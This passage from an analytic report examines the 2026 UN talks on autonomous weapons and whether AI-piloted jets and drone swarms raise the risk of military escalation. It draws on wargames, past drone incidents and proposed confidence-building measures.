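The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement"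 and said a binding instrument was still possible.

The members decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that Russia prolonged the talks to resist stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, while more than 100 states wanted a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cited 163 states that had called for negotiations on an instrument in a UN resolution in October. Some of them may not insist that the instrument be binding.

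Supporters of a binding rule argue that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reported the ICRC's concern that this uncertainty makes it harder to follow the laws that protect civilians. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for rules before armed forces come to depend on these weapons.

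The United States argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. American officials have also said that the country may have to build autonomous weapons if its rivals do. The laws of war already apply to these weapons. A new treaty would be hard to verify, because a software change could let a drone strike without the human permission it previously needed.

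The American claim about accuracy may prove correct, but no published trial supports it with a count of wrongly chosen targets. The difficulty of verifying compliance is a stronger objection, although it would also apply to any voluntary promise. A rule that limited the area and duration of each attack might change little for the United States, whose directive already requires weapons to stay within the commander's intended limits. A binding version would make it harder for a government to loosen those limits on its own.

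The expert group has until 2028 to finish its work. The US Air Force plans to choose its main supplier of CCA mission software by then.

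## Whether these systems make escalation more likely

A mistaken strike could kill the wrong people and also draw another country into a war or make an existing war worse. Political scientists call this escalation. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) defines it as the patterns by which a crisis expands in intensity or scope. A country escalates if it answers a warning shot with a missile or spreads the fighting to a new region.

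*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report for the think tank CNAS by the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart, distinguishes accidental escalation from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an unplanned event, such as a collision, while inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect nobody foresaw. Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, for example, brought Britain into the First World War. Better testing can make accidents rarer, but it does much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because a swarm could work perfectly and still alarm an enemy who mistakes its search pattern for the start of an attack.

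There is little evidence on whether AI-piloted jets and drone swarms make escalation more likely. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concluded that AI is too new in nuclear forces for anyone to measure its effect on the risk of war. AI-piloted jets and swarms are also too new for anyone to measure their effect. The debate therefore relies on arguments, a few wargames and incidents with older technology.

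### Less time to decide

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that military AI may push decision makers to react faster, which could lead to miscalculation and even affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Horowitz explained that people under time pressure rely more on snap judgements.

The argument that autonomous weapons make escalation more likely assumes that they speed up fighting, that faster fighting leaves leaders less time to decide, and that leaders with less time make worse decisions about war. Autonomous weapons clearly do speed up fighting at close range, and it is plausible that leaders with less time make worse decisions. The weakest premise is that faster fighting leaves leaders less time.

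| Situation | Time available |
|---|---|
| Jets 2,000 feet apart, closing at 1,200 mph | 1.1 seconds |
| Jets 5 miles apart, closing at the same speed | 15 seconds |
| Jets 40 miles apart, closing at the same speed | 2 minutes |
| Drone in Lithuanian airspace, September 2026 | about 30 minutes |
| Government deciding how to answer the loss of an aircraft | usually hours or days |

The top row matches the X-62A's closest passes in 2023. Nobody could approve each manoeuvre at that range. At 40 miles, the jets get about 3.3 miles closer while a person takes ten seconds to approve a shot, which is a real disadvantage but often an acceptable one. NATO jets had far longer over Lithuania, where a drone spent about half an hour in the country's airspace before they shot it down, according to The Korea Times' *NATO jets down drone over Lithuania* (2026).

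A jet can lose a dogfight in seconds without forcing its government to make a decision that quickly. The exception is a war that the opening minutes could settle. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argued that missiles give a large advantage to whichever navy attacks effectively first. If a fleet of 15 ships sinks eight ships from a fleet of 20 in a surprise salvo, it then outnumbers its enemy by 15 to 12. If both sides know this, each has a reason to shoot early in a crisis, and drones that find the other fleet sooner could add to that pressure. However, the pressure comes mainly from the missiles and would exist without AI.

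Horowitz pointed out that faster software can also give leaders more time to check whether a missile warning is real, by recognising the launch sooner. He also noted that nuclear-armed states already plan for sudden defeat in a conventional war, so a faster defeat would not necessarily panic them. This is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share a command network, because an attack on one would threaten the other.

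### When software reacts to software

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* described the fear of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a clash before people can intervene. Harvard's Belfer Center argued that relying too heavily on AI could cause unintended engagements and leave diplomats less room to resolve a crisis.

For a flash war to happen, each side's software must respond without waiting for a person, each response must be stronger than the move that prompted it, and nobody can step in quickly enough. A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the responses. If each one is k times as strong as the last, then after n moves the clash is kⁿ times as intense as when it began. Suppose the two sides make one move every two seconds, so that 20 moves take 40 seconds:

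- With k = 1.2, the clash ends up about 38 times as intense.
- With k = 0.8, it fades to about 1% of its original intensity.

The rules in the software determine whether a clash grows or fades, and speed affects only how soon that happens. An air force could in principle prevent a flash war without slowing its jets by programming them to answer each move with a slightly weaker one. But such a jet would keep backing down against an opponent that kept escalating, which few air forces would accept.

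American policy leaves the decision to release a CCA's weapons to a person, so two such jets could respond to each other with increasingly aggressive manoeuvres but could not start shooting by themselves. This is a strong safeguard, but the person still has to decide in a situation that software created. An operator who sees two jets flying at each other, each apparently taking aim, may approve a shot that nobody would have considered a minute earlier.

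Defensive systems are more likely to start a flash war, because they have the least time to react and governments are more willing to let them fire automatically. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, however, judged the danger less prominent for systems that only intercept incoming weapons, but noted that these systems could mistake a civilian aircraft for a threat.

CNAS warned that a country could also harass an uncrewed aircraft to learn how it is programmed to respond. Countries already probe crewed aircraft this way, but software that gives the same response each time would reveal more.

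### An accident that looks like an order

CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* argued that uncrewed systems increase the potential for coordination errors, so a country's forces may act in ways its leaders don't intend. The lower risk to personnel can also lead to less scrutiny of the systems' operators.

An error like this leads to escalation only if the other side thinks it was deliberate. This is plausible because an outsider can't readily tell whether a drone is flying by remote control or by itself. If a Chinese drone swerves into an American ship, the captain sees the same swerve whether an officer ordered it, an AI agent caused it or a sensor failed. The two governments might also disagree about whose waters the collision happened in.

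People have caused such accidents for decades, and governments have usually kept them from starting wars. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft over Cuba without permission from Moscow. The United States nearly struck the island's air defences in response, but the two sides avoided war. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. The Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew for days, but the two countries settled the matter diplomatically. CNAS acknowledged that few major wars have begun with an accident.

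In the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, false radar returns helped convince Americans that North Vietnamese boats had attacked US ships, and the United States then escalated sharply. But CNAS added that the defence secretary appears to have lied to Congress to widen American involvement. This suggests that bad data is more dangerous when leaders already want to act on it.

Software could make accidents easier to forgive, since a government can blame a malfunction without blaming its own officers. But it could also make other governments less willing to believe that an incident was an accident. One drone that crosses a border may be lost, but a fault shared by many drones could send 20 across at once, which would look very much like an attack.

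### When a loss costs no lives

Governments may take more risks with aircraft that have nobody aboard. In a book covered by MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that countries are more willing to send drones into disputes but less likely to retaliate when another country shoots one down.

Lin-Greenberg tested the claim about retaliation with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams of American military planners and gave them 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between two invented countries. A missile had brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and three learned that it was a plane whose four crew members had died.

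| What the teams did or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish the other country | 0 | 2 |

Only the three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended military strikes. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be exactly those three is one in 35. The discussions also suggest that the type of aircraft mattered. Players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a drone still wanted to respond, with diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force.

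In the wargames, losing the crewed plane also meant four deaths, so the results can't separate the effect of the aircraft from that of the deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers and varied what happened to the pilot. On a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike, officers chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. They seem to see an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself, apart from any deaths.

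All of this evidence comes from Americans with military backgrounds, and elected leaders may worry more about public opinion. The teams also faced a fixed scenario with no active opponent. Lin-Greenberg cautioned that repeated losses might eventually bring a harsher response. In another wargame, he found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation.

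This last finding matters because more frequent losses could cancel out the restraint shown after each one. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns a year, each with a 10% chance of starting a wider conflict. If drone patrols lead to 20 shootdowns a year, each with a 1% chance, the expected number of wider conflicts is still 0.2 a year. The experiments give good reason to think the chance per shootdown is lower for drones, but they don't show how many more shootdowns there would be.

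Lin-Greenberg's results also apply only to cases where the drone is shot down. If an AI-piloted jet killed a foreign pilot, the country that owned the jet would have lost nothing, but the pilot's country would have a death to respond to. Nothing in the results suggests that it would hold back because a machine killed the pilot.

Two recent studies examine people's views on using autonomous weapons, but neither shows whether the weapons make escalation more likely. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on how a weapon's autonomy affects the American public's support for using force, trust in the weapon and blame of drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a cross-national experiment on support for using such weapons, including whether the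 risk of hitting the wrong target affects that support. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people would want to retaliate after an autonomous weapon attacked their own side.

### RAND's game with autonomous forces

The best-known attempt to study autonomous forces on both sides is a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems.

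According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary of the wargame, Japan and the United States held an exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side. After the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

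Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This partly fits Lin-Greenberg's results. In the wargame, the loss of an uncrewed ship and uncrewed aircraft led Japan and the United States to sink one submarine, while the first deaths led China to launch a full-scale missile attack. But sinking the submarine was a deadly response to the loss of machines, and none of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams recommended such a response.

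RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves supports an explanation based on unclear signals and human decisions at least as well. The Americans had time to consider the one-ship blockade and still could not work out what it meant, so slower machines would not have solved that problem. People in Japan and the United States then chose to sink the submarine. RAND also warned that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

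It was one game with imaginary autonomous systems, whose behaviour reflected what the designers and players expected of future AI. The game is therefore useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong, but not for estimating how likely they are.

RAND concluded more generally that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can stop to think and losing machines matters less than losing people. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The US Air Force's plan for CCAs is close to the safer arrangement, but the drones will fly alongside crewed fighters, so an enemy aiming at a drone may kill a pilot.

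The safer mix also put Japan and the United States at a disadvantage in the game. They relied more on human decisions and ended up reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated. A government that fears losing the initiative might therefore hand more decisions to machines even if it understands the danger.

### Swarms that could hunt nuclear forces

A nuclear-armed state deters attack partly by ensuring that some of its weapons would survive one. It hides missiles on submarines or moves them on trucks. Horowitz described how drones that watch large areas for long periods, combined with software that quickly merges data from many sensors, could help an enemy find those trucks. Seabed sensors could help it find submarines passing through narrow waters. A state that feared losing its weapons might use them first in a crisis.

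A successful attack would have to be almost perfect. If a state has 100 missile trucks and a swarm has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about one in 38,000. Even at 99% per truck, at least one would survive almost two times in three. Horowitz added that the attacker has to track every truck at once and pass on their positions, and that the trucks can move before the weapons arrive. Continuously tracking submarines looks harder still, because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly.

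These obstacles should deter a careful attacker, but they may not reassure the defender, who has to worry about what the attacker believes. Losing 90 trucks would be a catastrophe even if ten survived. Horowitz expects states with less confidence in their nuclear forces to be more tempted by risky automation, and he named North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples.

The swarms that armed forces have shown in public are still some way from posing this danger. Units have used groups of three to eight drones in combat and field trials, and no announced trial has involved searching for moving missile trucks across a defended country.

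### Pressure to field systems early

Each side may also rush because it expects the other to. The Belfer Center argued that American autonomous weapons would probably spur China to build more of its own, and that an arms race could favour China because of its factories and lower costs. Countries in such a race can come to see testing as a delay that puts them behind.

Horowitz also thinks the risk is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough about a new system to put it into service while it still has serious safety problems. He described three stages in how people come to trust a technology. At first they expect too much of it and miss its errors. After some failures they trust it too little. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

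His main counterargument is that armed forces want their weapons to work, and that doubts about testing have slowed the American military's adoption of AI. This is convincing for nuclear weapons, where one error could be disastrous and commanders guard their control closely, but less so for cheap uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force ordered CCAs before one had fired a missile, and accepts some risk of losing prototypes to find faults sooner. That tolerance for failure may be sensible during development, but it would be dangerous on armed patrols near a rival's border.

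### What past incidents show

Earlier incidents with drones and automated defences provide some evidence about how governments react, but none of those described here is known to have involved an AI pilot or a coordinated swarm.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Tensions were already high after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran. The United States responded with a cyberattack, but the incident did not start a wider war. The World (2022) judged that this was because the aircraft was a drone, and President Trump gave a similar reason: "We had nobody in the drone." The case supports Lin-Greenberg's findings, though a leader's public explanation may leave out other reasons for restraint.

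Two shootdowns by Turkey in 2015 come closer to a comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Because the same two countries were involved both times, the pair is more informative than either incident alone. But losing a crewed aircraft doesn't have to lead to war. When North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force but didn't go to war.

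In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, causing it to crash. Shugart noted that the fighter's behaviour would have broken an agreement between the two countries if the drone had carried a crew. The incident suggests that pilots may treat drones more roughly than crewed aircraft, and that losing a drone does not have to lead to a larger clash. It is weak evidence about the dangers of AI, because humans were flying both aircraft, the MQ-9 remotely.

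The Patriot missile strikes on friendly aircraft in 2003 are more relevant to automated decisions. Horowitz attributed them to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. They show that a mature, well-funded defence system can misidentify aircraft and that its operators may fail to catch the error. They are weak evidence about escalation because the victims were on the same side. A similar mistake against a neutral country's aircraft during a crisis would be a much harder test.

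The most useful recent case is the drones that have entered NATO countries during the war in Ukraine. In September 2025 allied jets shot down four of about 20 Russian drones over Poland. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026) reported that NATO countries had long held back from shooting drones down for fear of escalation, but were becoming less reluctant. Allied jets shot down drones over Estonia, Latvia and Romania in the spring and summer of 2026, and over Lithuania in September. Shephard's *November land forces roundup* (2026) reported another Russian drone over Poland on 23 November.

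The cause of an incursion is often unclear. Western officials suspect that some are deliberate provocations, but other drones have probably strayed by mistake or after Ukrainian defences hit them. Russian jamming has also diverted Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states and Finland. A drone over Estonia could therefore be a Russian attack or a Ukrainian weapon that has gone off course. Accidents can look like deliberate attacks, but so far governments have handled these incidents without going to war.

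That record is encouraging but much too short to show how likely an incursion is to start a war. Romania recorded more than 40 incursions in the first half of 2026. If each had been an independent test, then by the rule of three, the chance of any one of them starting a war could still be as high as about 7%. Even at 1% each, 80 incursions a year would give a 55% chance of at least one war. The true figure is presumably far lower, but that judgment rests more on NATO's caution and Russia's interest in avoiding a war with the alliance than on the number of incidents that ended safely.

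### Rules, signals and hotlines

Most proposals to reduce these risks are confidence-building measures, agreements that make military behaviour easier to predict without banning a weapon. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It made collisions between their navies rarer and less serious, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s.

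The 2014 agreement between the United States and China on encounters at sea and in the air appears to leave out uncrewed warships. It has a rule against shining lasers at the other side's personnel, but none against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Shugart suggested extending the agreement and adding new measures, but each side could only partly check the other's compliance with several of them.

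| Proposed measure | Can the other side check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speeds and distances in encounters | Yes, with radar and cameras | A country can break the rule on purpose |
| Identification signals | Yes, by comparing them with other sensors | They reveal where an aircraft is |
| A warning that an aircraft is out of control | Hardly | The owner may not know, or may be lying |
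| Zones where uncrewed aircraft fly unarmed | Sometimes, by looking | An internal bay can hide a missile |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Hardly | Depends on trust |

Identification signals and encounter rules look the most promising because compliance is visible and both sides benefit from avoiding collisions. They would help most in peacetime, because a stealthy jet could broadcast its position on a routine patrol with little disadvantage but won't do so on a combat mission.

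A warning that an aircraft has "gone rogue" would address accidents more directly. If it arrived in time, it could stop the other side from treating a malfunction as an attack. But a country could send a false warning to cover a deliberate attack, and other countries would then stop believing such warnings.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept military hotlines that helped to defuse crises, but a hotline works only if both sides answer. Shugart wrote that China tends to treat such links as a reward for good American behaviour, so it may not answer when relations are worst. Governments respond too slowly for a hotline to stop a collision, but a call can help to prevent the retaliation that might follow hours later.

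CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution tested some of these ideas in a tabletop exercise about a future South China Sea crisis in which China and the United States both deployed large uncrewed forces. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused, because their own systems would at least behave predictably and they would probably programme them that way anyway. But CNAS cautioned that either side might set the rules aside in a full crisis. Its proposal lets each country exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from every rule except the ban on carrying nuclear weapons. That clause may be necessary to get an agreement, but it lets either country suspend most of the rules in a crisis, when they would be most useful.

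Horowitz proposed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", which would give countries a regular forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Officials who know each other's systems would find it easier to judge whether a strange manoeuvre was a fault. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are about limits on the weapons themselves, so both efforts could go ahead at the same time.

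Governments' strongest commitments to limit military AI concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should control that decision, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* noted that an American defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. These commitments are valuable, but they don't cover conventional drones that threaten nuclear weapons. A government could promise to keep its swarms away from the areas where a rival hides its missile trucks, but the rival would first have to reveal those areas.
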